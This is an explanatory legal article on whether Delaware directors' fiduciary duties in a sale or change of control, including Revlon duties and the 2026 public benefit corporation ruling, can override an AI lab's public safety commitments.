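# Can fiduciary duties in an acquisition or sale override an AI lab's safety commitments?

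## What are fiduciary duties and safety commitments, and how could they collide?

A company's directors have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act with care and loyalty towards the company and the people it is run for. Several AI companies ("labs") have also made safety commitments, which are promises to test a model before release, or to restrict, delay or stop developing it if it looks too dangerous. A board can usually honour both without much difficulty, but they could conflict when a lab is sold.

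Suppose an AI lab has publicly promised not to release any model above a stated danger threshold, such as one that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, until certain safeguards work. Its shares trade at $100. A larger company offers $150 in cash for every share, but the buyer's executives say they won't keep the promise because they can only earn back the premium by releasing the next model this year. Shareholders would receive 50% more than the market price. People outside the company would bear any added risk, but they have no vote on the sale.

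### What directors owe, and to whom

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute gives the job of running a company to its board of directors. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, divides directors' fiduciary duties into care and loyalty.

The duty of care governs how directors reach a decision. They have to inform themselves, read critically what managers give them and take expert advice where they need it. Judges step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A clause in the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that binds the board, can also protect directors from paying damages for lapses of care, though not for disloyalty. In the invented case, care would mean getting a proper valuation of the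 lab and finding out what the safeguards do before deciding what they are worth.

The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests a decision serves. A director who expects a senior job with the buyer has a conflict of interest, and so does one who fights the sale to keep a board seat. Loyalty also sets a goal for directors, which could conflict with safety commitments. In *Trados* (2013), a suit over the sale of a software company, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try to maximise the corporation's value over the long term for the benefit of its stockholders. They may raise wages or give to charity, because they can defend such spending as good for profits later. The court quoted a summary of this position, that "stockholders' best interest must always, within legal limits, be the end."

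An ordinary company can therefore pay for a good deal of safety. Its board can argue that safeguards prevent lawsuits, keep customers and head off harsher regulation, and a court is unlikely to object. But this defence depends entirely on the company's long-term profits. Shareholders who sell for $150 in cash won't share in those profits, so the defence gives them no obvious reason to accept less today.

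Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, described the pressure a high offer puts on directors to the Associated Press, in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police the public square in 2022, Gadinis said, refusing Musk's offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

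That may be right about Twitter, but it goes further than the general rule in *Trados*, where the court held that a deal ending the shareholders' investment must bring them more than the company would otherwise have earned for them. This sets a minimum for a sale, but does not by itself oblige a board to accept every offer above it. Directors also do not have to do what most shareholders want at a given moment; the court repeated an earlier judge's remark that "directors are not thermometers". A separate rule, the Revlon duty, puts stronger pressure on directors. It requires the directors of an ordinary Delaware company to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders once they sell control.

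### What directors should do and what a court will check

Delaware judges distinguish between the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, and the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when someone sues. H2O's *Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review*, part of an open legal casebook, describes the standard of conduct for care as the care that a reasonably prudent person in a similar position would think appropriate. According to the *Trados* decision, the standard of review is always more forgiving of directors than the standard of conduct.

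How forgiving depends on the directors' position:

- **Business judgment rule.** If most of the board is disinterested and independent, the court presumes that an informed decision made in good faith should stand, even if it turns out badly.
- **Enhanced scrutiny.** Some situations tempt even honest directors, above all takeover defences and sales of control. Here the court looks at whether they acted reasonably.
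- **Entire fairness.** If a majority of the board has an actual conflict, the directors generally have to show that the deal was fair to the corporation.

Courts also long applied the fairness test to deals with a controlling stockholder, one with enough votes or influence to direct the company. Since March 2025, such deals can avoid this test by meeting set conditions, under amendments that Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* describes as statutory safe harbours.

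How closely a court would review the invented lab's board depends on the decision. Setting the danger threshold in an ordinary year is a business judgment, while putting up defences against the bidder, or agreeing to sell to it, brings enhanced scrutiny. Because the standard of review is more lenient than the standard of conduct, a judge may leave alone a board that had thin reasons for its decision, whether it kept the promise or dropped it.

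### Why Delaware

In disputes about directors' duties, American courts apply the law of the state where the company is incorporated, even if its offices are elsewhere. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of American companies going public are incorporated in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The state has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges have written most of modern American corporate case law. Appeals go straight to the state's supreme court. Four of the five labs discussed below answer to boards of Delaware companies, while xAI's parent is a Texas corporation.

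### Where a safety commitment can sit

Whether the hypothetical lab's promise would survive the bid depends heavily on where its founders wrote it down. The four possible places differ in who can change the promise and who can sue over it.

The weakest kind of safety commitment is a policy. A board that adopts a release threshold can revoke it the next day, and so can a board that a new owner installs. Outsiders normally have no standing to enforce it. Investors or customers might sue the company for misleading them about what it was doing, but the company can avoid that claim by announcing the change. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

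A contract is harder to escape because both sides must agree to change it. A lab might promise a government agency, a cloud supplier or an investor that it will hold back certain models, and that party can sue if the lab breaks the promise. But courts usually award money, and a supplier's loss from the release of a dangerous model is hard to measure. A rich buyer may treat the damages as part of the price of the deal. The other party can also agree to excuse the lab from the promise. Members of the public, whom the promise protects, usually cannot sue to enforce it.

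A clause in the certificate of incorporation binds the directors, and stockholders can go to court if the board ignores it. Changing it takes a board resolution, a stockholder vote and a filing with the state. This can be slow at a company with dispersed owners, but fast when one person controls enough votes, as at Meta. On 19 October 2026, Meta's board approved a new certificate creating a class of non-voting shares, on the recommendation of a committee of independent directors, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). The next day, seven Chan Zuckerberg holding companies with about 56.1% of the votes approved it by written consent, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). No other shareholder's approval was necessary. The amendment did not concern safety, but a safety clause with no special protection could be removed the same way.

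Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market flotation, gives the purpose in its certificate as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The wording sets no release threshold, so it leaves the board to judge whether a particular release serves that purpose.

Last, a safety commitment can be written into a statute. If the law forbids releasing the model without safeguards, the board, the shareholders and the buyer cannot waive that rule. Only the legislature can change it, though a court can strike it down. A regulator or attorney general usually enforces it, and private people can sue only where the statute lets them. Fiduciary duty then no longer conflicts with the commitment, because directors may not break the law to make a profit, as the State of Delaware's guide makes clear.

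Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware who wrote the blunt sentence quoted in *Trados*, puts most of his hope in outside regulation. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) argues that technology managers face the same investor pressure to put profit first as managers elsewhere, and that large institutional investors can have them replaced if returns disappoint. Strine also suggests better board committees and more room for employees to object, but he starts with regulation because, he reasons, companies selling tobacco, asbestos and opioids did not restrain themselves.

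### How control can pass

A change of control is any transaction that gives a different person or group the power to decide how the company is run. The effect on the four layers depends on the type of transaction.

In a **merger**, the two boards sign an agreement and the target's stockholders vote on it. The target's contracts generally carry over to the combined business, but the merger agreement can replace the target's certificate of incorporation through the same vote. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026.

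In a **tender offer**, the bidder bypasses the board and offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. With enough shares, it can elect new directors. A successful offer leaves every policy, contract and clause in place at first, but the new owner can then start removing whatever its votes allow.

In an **asset sale**, the buyer acquires the model weights, chips and intellectual property, but not the company itself. The certificate of incorporation stays with the seller, so a safety clause in it may end up binding a company that no longer owns those assets. The buyer takes on only the contracts it agrees to, plus any obligations that the law attaches to the assets.

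In a **rescue financing**, which may not look like a sale, a lab that is running out of money issues new shares to an investor who demands board seats or vetoes in return. If the company already has enough authorised shares, existing shareholders may not get a vote, and the directors may see insolvency as the only alternative.

Finally, the company can **convert to a different legal form**, for example from a nonprofit into a business, or from a company with a public purpose into one without. The directors may then owe their duties to different people, even if the managers and offices stay the same.

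### Who owns the main labs in late 2026

Two of the five leading American-owned labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and the other three are part of ordinary corporations. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit.

OpenAI took its present form in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the business, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the business through special rights to appoint directors, not the size of its stake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation was still in control in December 2026. OpenAI has filed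 to go public, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after the merger, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. Its owner may soon change shape again: SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) mentions a possible combination with Tesla. Musk has about 84% of SpaceX's votes, by the count of the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

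| Lab | Company whose board decides | Legal form | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware PBC | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director and can replace them at any time |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Delaware PBC, listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, chooses a majority of directors, within limits; the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |
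| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | Ordinary corporation formed in Delaware, listed | Alphabet's two founders, who have long held a majority of its votes |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Ordinary Delaware corporation, listed | Mark Zuckerberg, through holding companies with about 56.1% of the votes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | SpaceX | Ordinary Texas corporation, listed | Elon Musk, with about 84% of the votes |

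None of these five companies closely resembles the hypothetical lab, which has scattered shareholders and a board that faces a bidder alone. A hostile buyer could purchase every publicly traded share of Meta or SpaceX and still lose the vote. At all five, someone already has enough power to block a sale or help it through, so the directors' duties only partly decide the outcome.

The problem has three parts, and the same lab could get a different answer to each. Does the law require the directors to drop the promise and take the $150? If not, may they do it anyway? And if they refuse, can the owners override them by replacing them, amending the certificate or selling their own shares?

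## When must the directors of an ordinary company take the highest price?

Directors take on the Revlon duty to seek the best price only when they sell control of the company or start a process to do so. A high offer alone does not trigger it. Until the duty begins, a lab's board has considerable room to keep a safety commitment, as long as it can defend the choice as good for the company and its shareholders, but afterwards it has very little. Delaware's courts set this rule in five takeover cases between 1985 and 2011.

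### Unocal: directors may defend the company

In April 1985 Mesa Petroleum, which owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. The remaining shareholders would later receive securities supposedly worth the same amount, which Unocal called junk bonds. Even a shareholder who thought $54 was too low had a reason to sell quickly, because anyone who held out risked being left with those securities.

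Unocal's board met for nine and a half hours, and its bankers advised that a sale of the whole company should bring more than $60 a share. The directors then offered to buy back shares from every shareholder except Mesa, in exchange for debt with a face value of $72 a share. A trial judge blocked the plan because it excluded Mesa, but the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Takeovers*.

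The judges worried about the "omnipresent specter" that directors might fight a bid mainly to keep their own positions. So before the business judgment rule protects a board, the board has to show that it investigated properly and had reasonable grounds for seeing a danger to the company. Its defence also has to be reasonable in relation to that danger. Courts still apply this enhanced scrutiny to takeover defences.

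The court let directors consider a bid's price, timing and legality, and its effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. An AI lab's board could cite the effect on the community to argue that a bidder who plans to abandon testing would put the public at risk. But the same court narrowed the grounds for that argument within a year.

### Revlon: directors become auctioneers

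Pantry Pride, a supermarket company run by Ronald Perelman, wanted to buy the cosmetics maker Revlon. In August 1985 Revlon's bankers advised the board that $45 a share was far too little, since a buyer could break the company up and make $60 to $70 a share. The directors adopted a poison pill, which makes a hostile takeover extremely expensive by giving the other shareholders valuable rights if a bidder's stake passes a set level. They also swapped 10 million of Revlon's shares for notes, a form of debt, and the terms of the notes limited what a new owner could do.

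Pantry Pride kept bidding, and the directors looked for a friendlier buyer. On 3 October they agreed to sell to Forstmann Little, a buyout firm, for $56 a share. The deal involved waiving the terms that protected the notes, whose price fell from about 100 to 87.5 within days. Noteholders telephoned the directors and threatened to sue.

When Pantry Pride bid $56.25, Forstmann offered $57.25 and promised to support the value of the notes. In return, Revlon's board gave Forstmann an exclusive negotiating position, a $25 million cancellation fee and an option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than the bankers thought they were worth. The option would make Revlon much less attractive to any other buyer. Pantry Pride raised its bid to $58 and asked the courts to strike down the option.

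In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), Justice Moore ruled for the bidder. He approved Revlon's poison pill and share swap because the directors had adopted them to resist a low bid when they did not plan to sell the company. But once the board let managers negotiate with other buyers, it had accepted that Revlon was for sale. The directors' job then changed from defending the company to acting as "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders".

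Revlon's directors replied that Unocal allowed them to consider noteholders. Moore agreed that a board may consider other groups if shareholders get some related benefit. But during an auction among active bidders, concern for anyone other than shareholders is inappropriate, because the board is no longer trying to preserve the business.

This is the biggest legal obstacle to a safety commitment in the sale of an ordinary lab. The people the commitment protects are in roughly the position of Revlon's noteholders, with two differences. The noteholders already had a contract, which Moore thought gave them all the protection they were due, while the public has no contract. Revlon's directors were also protecting themselves from a lawsuit. But Moore's rule covers non-shareholders in general, so a lab's board probably could not escape it by showing that its motives were better.

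### Time: directors may keep a long-term plan

In March 1989 the magazine publisher Time agreed to merge with the film and music company Warner. Time had spent several years planning a move into entertainment, although some of its outside directors feared for the independence of its journalism. In June the film company Paramount made an uninvited cash offer for Time. Paramount raised its bid to $200 a share, and Time's directors replied that the company was not for sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Time Inc. Battle*.

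Time's shareholders might well have voted down the Warner merger to take Paramount's cash. The directors therefore turned the merger into a purchase, which did not need their shareholders' approval, and began by offering $70 a share for 51% of Warner. Paramount and some of Time's shareholders sued. At trial, Chancellor William Allen ruled for the board, writing that "Directors, not shareholders, are charged with the duty to manage the firm", as the Los Angeles Times' *Paramount Loses Its Bid to Block Time-Warner Deal* reported.

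The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time, Inc.* (1989) that Time had not put itself up for sale by agreeing to merge with Warner, so its directors had no duty to hold an auction or get the highest price in the short term. The court also rejected the argument that an all-cash offer for every share can threaten a company only by being too low, since such an offer can also threaten the company's plans. Directors need not give up "a deliberately conceived corporate plan" for a quick shareholder profit unless there is clearly no basis for sustaining the plan.

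A lab's directors could have such a plan if they believed that careful testing would win government contracts and business customers who would avoid a less reliable rival, making the lab worth more in ten years. They could turn down a high bid to pursue it. Their case would be weaker if they defended testing as good in itself, because the Court of Chancery later held in eBay v. Newmark (2010) that Time does not protect a company's culture for its own sake.

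### QVC: what counts as selling control

Paramount became the target four years later, when its board agreed in September 1993 to merge with Viacom, a media company in which Sumner Redstone controlled about 85% of the voting shares. QVC, a television shopping channel, then offered $80 a share, over $10 more than Viacom had offered.

Paramount's directors had already promised Viacom not to seek other bids, agreed to a $100 million termination fee, and given Viacom an option on nearly a fifth of Paramount's shares. By late October, that option was worth more than $200 million. Viacom then raised its offer to $85 a share, and QVC raised its own to $90. The directors still preferred Viacom. They called QVC's offer too conditional, and several thought Viacom gave Paramount a better future.

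The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for QVC in *Paramount Communications v. QVC Network* (Chief Justice Veasey, 1994) because the deal would have changed who controlled Paramount. A changing group of unconnected investors held most of the votes, and the deal would have let Redstone elect the board, amend the certificate of incorporation or force the remaining shareholders to sell. Buyers normally pay extra for that power, and shareholders can sell it only once, so the directors had to get the best value for it.

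Paramount's directors said they had chosen Viacom as part of a long-term strategy, as Time's board had chosen Warner. Veasey answered that the new controlling stockholder could change the strategy. The same reasoning would apply to a lab's board that accepted a lower price from a buyer with a good safety record. Veasey also held that the promise to Viacom could not excuse the directors from considering QVC's offer, because contract terms that conflict with fiduciary duties are unenforceable. A lab that signs with a careful buyer therefore can't rely on an exclusivity clause to block a higher bid.

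The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that Revlon can mean a standard of conduct (get the best price) or a standard of review (enhanced scrutiny). (In July 2026, the Court of Chancery held in Drakes Landing that the standard of conduct does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation.) Under enhanced scrutiny, directors must prove that they were well informed and acted reasonably. But Veasey told judges to look for "a reasonable decision, not a perfect decision", and to respect a board's choice among reasonable options.

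### Mergers paid for in shares

Time and QVC together show why a merger paid for in shares can fall outside the price duty. Time's shareholders would have owned part of a larger company that still had no controlling stockholder, so they could have sold their shares at a premium in a later takeover. Paramount's shareholders would have lost that chance because Redstone would have controlled the merged company.

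Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law firm's guide for directors that it updated in June 2026, lists the events that trigger the duty. For an ordinary Delaware lab with dispersed shareholders, they would work roughly like this:

| What the lab's board does | Does the price duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Turns down an uninvited bid because it prefers its own plan | No |
| Agrees to sell the whole lab for cash | Yes |
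| Merges for shares with a widely held company such as Microsoft | Generally no, because no one gains control |
| Merges for shares with Meta, where Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Yes |
| Responds to a bid by dropping its strategy and breaking up the lab | Yes |

Deals paid for partly in cash are harder to classify. In a 2011 case about the packaging company Smurfit-Stone, the Court of Chancery thought the duty probably applied to a merger paid for half in cash and half in shares.

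So the directors of an ordinary lab have more freedom to choose a merger partner based on the partner's approach to safety if that partner is widely held and pays in shares. They can then treat the merger as a business strategy and need not find the highest bidder. They would still have to persuade their shareholders, who normally vote on a merger and might prefer a cash offer from someone else. The combined company's board could also abandon the testing policy later.

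### Airgas: directors may go on refusing

Air Products, which sells industrial gases, spent over a year trying to buy its competitor Airgas. In February 2010 it publicly offered $60 a share in cash, and by December it had raised the offer to $70, which it called its "best and final" price. Airgas's directors thought the company would be worth at least $78 in a sale. They kept a poison pill in place, so shareholders could not accept.

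In September the shareholders had elected three of Air Products' candidates to the Airgas board. But after the directors consulted three outside financial advisers, the new members also voted to reject the $70 offer, and one of them said, "We have to protect the pill."

Chandler (2011), in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, reluctantly ruled for the Airgas board. Chandler, who headed the Court of Chancery, thought the pill had already served its purpose, because Airgas's shareholders were sophisticated and had had plenty of time to learn what the directors thought of the bid. He also doubted that a low price alone could threaten them. But Delaware Supreme Court precedents, including *Time*, required him to rule for the board. Under those precedents, a board that reasonably and in good faith believes a bid is too low can use a pill to block it, even if most shareholders want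 to accept.

Chandler denied that this lets directors "just say no". They first have to convince a judge that they investigated the bid and had real grounds for resisting it. The bidder can also keep trying to elect a majority of the board, though this takes longer when only some of the seats come up for election each year, as at Airgas. Airgas's shareholders eventually did well out of the refusal, as the French company Air Liquide bought Airgas in 2016 for $143 a share.

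The lab could therefore refuse the $150 bid. The Airgas argument would work if the directors had good evidence that the lab was worth more than $150. If their own advisers valued it at $120, they would have to rely on Time and show that they were pursuing a serious long-term plan. The law would not require them to drop their safety promise in either case, but a court would expect them to explain the refusal in terms of the interests of the company and its shareholders.

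### Two bids for one lab

Suppose the directors of an ordinary lab have already decided to sell it. The lab has 100 million shares and no controlling stockholder. One buyer offers $60 a share in cash and signs a binding promise to keep testing every model before release. Another offers $66 in cash and makes no such promise. The directors would like the testing to continue, but choosing the first bid would cost stockholders $600 million.

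If both bids are equally likely to close, and on the same date, the board cannot choose the $60 bid for the sake of the testing. Shareholders who have been cashed out won't share in any benefit from the testing. The directors would be giving up some of the shareholders' price to help someone else, as Revlon's board did with the noteholders.

However, a board can consider more than the headline price. Veasey, using a list from an earlier case, allowed directors to consider a bid's financing, its legality and the risk that it won't close. They may also consider the bidder's background and its plans for the company, but only for "their effects on stockholder interests".

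A lower bid could be worth more to shareholders than a higher one if it is much more likely to close. Suppose the lab's shares would drop to $45 if a deal collapsed, and the $60 bid has a 98% chance of closing. That bid is worth about $59.70 a share (0.98 × $60 + 0.02 × $45). The $66 bid is worth less only if its chance of closing is below 70%.

Testing might affect those odds. A government reviewing the deal on national security grounds could object to a buyer who refuses to test. If a statute requires the tests, the higher bidder's plans may be illegal. Senior researchers might resign before closing and give the buyer an excuse to withdraw. The directors could consider all of these risks, but they would need evidence that the risks outweighed the extra $6.

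Delay also reduces the value of a bid. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $66 paid a year from now is worth $60 today. Moore made the same kind of adjustment in Revlon, noting that the time value of money made Forstmann's bid less superior than it looked.

Directors can count the risk of future lawsuits against an offer paid in the buyer's shares, but normally not against a cash offer. If the buyer releases an untested model that injures people, the victims will sue the company, which by then belongs to the buyer. Shareholders who sold for cash normally keep it, so the board can't use those lawsuits as a reason to accept a lower price. But if the buyer pays in its own shares, the lab's shareholders will own part of the business that faces the claims, and the directors may reduce their estimate of what the shares are worth.

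The board may not value a bid lower solely because of the danger to the public, and it may not accept a lower price because the directors or employees feel loyal to the lab's original mission.

The directors can still try to save the testing through negotiation. They might ask the first buyer to match $66, or the second to accept the testing promise without lowering its price. If the bids were then equal, choosing the one with the testing promise would cost shareholders nothing, and a court would have little reason to object. But the directors would first have to give both buyers a fair chance to improve their offers, since Moore warned boards against playing favourites among similar bids.

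The directors could also call off the sale. The Faegre Drinker guide notes that Revlon does not oblige a board to sell the company, so the directors can keep the lab independent if they reasonably think that is better, though they should expect questions about their motives. In Gantler v. Stephens (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the directors of a small bank's parent company of ending a sale process to protect their own interests.

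### What happens if directors take the lower bid anyway?

The directors' first problem would be that the $66 bidder could ask a judge to stop the sale before it closed, as Pantry Pride and QVC did. Kotler and McDonald report in *Developments in M&A Litigation* that Delaware rulings have since sharply limited injunctions based on Revlon. Judges are especially reluctant to block the only available deal, because shareholders might then end up with nothing. But here there is a better offer, so an injunction would be a serious possibility.

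After a sale closes, directors have considerable protection from damages, because most large Delaware companies have adopted the certificate clause that covers lapses of care. In 2007 the board of the chemical company Lyondell accepted a cash offer of $48 a share for the company a week after receiving it. The directors spent less than seven hours on the decision and did not look for other buyers, and a shareholder sued.

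In Lyondell v. Ryan (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors. Because of the protective clause, the shareholder had to show that the directors acted in bad faith by knowingly and completely failing to try for the best price. An imperfect attempt did not count as bad faith. The court also held that the price duty began only when the directors started negotiating a sale, not two months earlier, when a likely bidder disclosed a stake in Lyondell.

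The clause protects careless directors better than idealistic ones. It covers a board that breaches its duty of care by forgetting to look for a higher bid. But if directors know they should seek the best price and deliberately accept $6 less for the public's sake, they have arguably acted in bad faith, which the clause does not cover. Moore called the favouring of Revlon's noteholders a breach of the duty of loyalty. The lab's directors would be safer if they had sincerely judged the $60 bid more valuable to shareholders, even if they were wrong.

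A shareholder vote can remove much of the directors' remaining legal risk. In Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule applies to a completed sale if disinterested shareholders approved it in a fully informed and uncoerced vote. This holding does not cover buyouts by a controlling stockholder. In a 2023 case about the technology company Edgio, the Court of Chancery held that even a fully informed and uncoerced vote does not defeat a request to remove takeover defences after closing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Corwin Cleansing Denied In Action For Post-Closing Injunctive Relief Under Unocal* (2023).

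If the lab's shareholders knew about the $66 bid and still voted for $60 with testing, a later claim for damages would probably fail. So the shareholders can knowingly give up money for safety, which the directors cannot do for them. The shareholders could also vote no and wait for the $66.

The certificate does not give the board's advisers the same protection. *Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) surveys later cases, including the sale of the ambulance company Rural/Metro. The Court of Chancery ordered the seller's bank in that sale to pay about $76 million for its part in the directors' breaches of duty. Banks therefore have their own reasons to worry when a client wants to take the lower bid.

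### Did Twitter's board have to sell to Elon Musk?

In April 2022 Twitter was an ordinary Delaware company with no controlling stockholder. Musk offered $54.20 a share in cash, or about $44 billion. The board quickly adopted a poison pill but agreed to sell at that price less than two weeks after the offer.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the directors would have breached their duties if they had refused this price because they distrusted Musk. Taken as a general rule, his claim conflicts with Time and Airgas. Twitter's board had not put the company up for sale when Musk made his offer, so the directors did not yet have a duty to get the highest price. They could have kept the poison pill in place if they had reasonable grounds to think that Twitter was worth more than $54.20 a share, or if they had a serious plan that they expected would serve shareholders better.

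On Gadinis's account, though, it is hard to see what those grounds would have been. Airgas's directors had outside advice that $70 was too low, but Gadinis says Musk's price was far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so the Airgas defence was unavailable. To use the defence in Time, Twitter's directors would have needed a plan for the company's future, and distrusting Musk would not have met that requirement. What Musk might do with the site after buying it would not change the cash shareholders received or Twitter's value as an independent company.

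So Gadinis is probably right about a board that privately thought the price excellent and refused only to protect public debate. But the high price alone would not have created a duty to sell. A board that honestly expected Twitter to become worth more could have refused the same offer.

By July technology shares had fallen, and Musk tried to back out. Twitter sued to hold him to the agreed price, and he completed the purchase in October. Once the directors had agreed to sell, they had to get shareholders the $54.20 a share, whatever they thought of Musk as an owner.

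## Does the duty to take the highest price apply to a public benefit corporation?

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) do not have to get the best price when they sell control of the company. The Court of Chancery reached this conclusion in July 2026, in a dispute over a student loan company. It was the court's first decision on the duties of PBC directors, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC lab's board can therefore accept less money to protect a safety commitment. But it can take the highest bid and drop the commitment, because the same law protects both choices.

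### What section 365 asks of directors

Delaware introduced PBCs in 2013, and nearly two dozen now trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to the law firm Weil. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The benefit can be a reduction in harm, so an AI lab could name preventing catastrophic accidents.

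Section 365(a) requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get, and it makes no exception for a sale. A PBC lab can defend a delay for extra testing by pointing to the people the model might hurt, even if the lab never recovers the money it loses by waiting.

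Section 365(b) is a safe harbour for directors. When a decision involves the balance, the law treats them as having satisfied their fiduciary duties if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet, since a decision fails only if no sensible person would approve it. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes 365(b) as a business judgment rule in statutory form.

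Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to the people the company affects or to those who benefit from its mission. A lab's board must consider people who might die in a pandemic that its model helped someone start, but those people can't sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can bring that suit.

The usual certificate clause protecting directors from damages does not cover bad faith or disloyalty. Section 365(c) says that a PBC director's failure to balance the three interests counts as neither under that clause, unless there is a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. Directors who never considered safety would therefore normally owe no damages, though a lab's founders could change that by writing a stricter rule into the certificate.

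Under section 365(c), owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest unless it would at an ordinary company. A lab's directors could therefore make a lot of money from a higher bid and still count as disinterested when they vote for it.

### How two lenders took over MPower

MPower Financing, a PBC, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. In late 2024 it seemed to be approaching profitability, but its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025, and it didn't have enough. In October it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but that effort failed.

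Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook recounted what followed in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), taking the facts from the shareholders' complaint. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held almost $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common shares, and Tilden Park had chosen two of the nine directors. On 20 January the funds offered MPower $15 million. Ten days later, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and asked for the right to convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each. The final terms set the conversion price at $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50.

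The conversion price determined how much of the company the funds would get. At $15.50 a share, $109 million of debt would have become about 7 million new shares, but at $2.25 it would become about 48 million. At the lower price, the funds would own nearly 85% of MPower, and everyone else's combined stake would fall from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the offer on 31 January but kept the right to look for a better one. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a special committee of three independent directors, which hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian. The committee asked Gordian to find the same amount of money with much less dilution. Other investors had from 6 to 15 March to study MPower's records and make proposals.

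MPower's lawyer recommended a shareholder vote on the deal, and the chief executive agreed. Phillip Riese, who later sat on the committee, had told the board in January that any deal that diluted shareholders should need their approval. One of Tilden Park's directors objected. In March, shareholders with more than half of MPower's stock wrote to the board to oppose the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a shareholder vote.

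The funds agreed to lend MPower about $28 million. They also gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new shares, new debt, mergers, a bankruptcy filing and the hiring or firing of managers. When Cook ruled, the record did not show whether the funds had converted their debt, although Morris Nichols' *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026), written by Tilden Park's lawyers, describes the conversion as complete.

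Shareholders who owned nearly 30% of the company sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties, and the funds of helping it do so. They mainly argued that Gordian had not searched hard enough, since it had not approached obvious investors such as Sallie Mae and SoFi and had turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered $20 million. They did not argue that the funds would treat students badly. Morrison Foerster points out that the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. On 29 July 2026 Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot bring the same claims again.

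### Why a duty to maximise price conflicts with the statute

Neither side disputed that the financing was a change of control, which would have triggered Revlon at an ordinary company. To decide whether and how Revlon applies to a PBC, Cook considered it first as a standard of conduct and then as a standard of review.

He rejected the standard of conduct because section 365(a) makes the other interests goals in their own right. A director can't treat price as the primary objective while balancing it against two other interests, and judges can't impose a duty that contradicts a statute. Even the plaintiffs accepted that a court would have to modify Revlon for a PBC.

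Leo Strine had reached the same view in a 2014 article that Cook cited. He thought releasing boards from the price duty was one of the PBC law's most important consequences. For an AI lab, it means the directors can choose a buyer based on the bidders' safety records and plans.

### What "PBC enhanced scrutiny" might involve

Cook was more cautious about abandoning enhanced scrutiny, because the implications of a change of control "do not vanish simply because a corporation is a public benefit corporation". Directors can still have selfish reasons to prefer one buyer, and a mission might make those reasons harder to detect. For example, a director who hopes for a job with the lower bidder could justify the choice by praising that bidder's commitment to safety.

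He suggested that a court might apply "PBC enhanced scrutiny", under which it would examine whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether this test exists.

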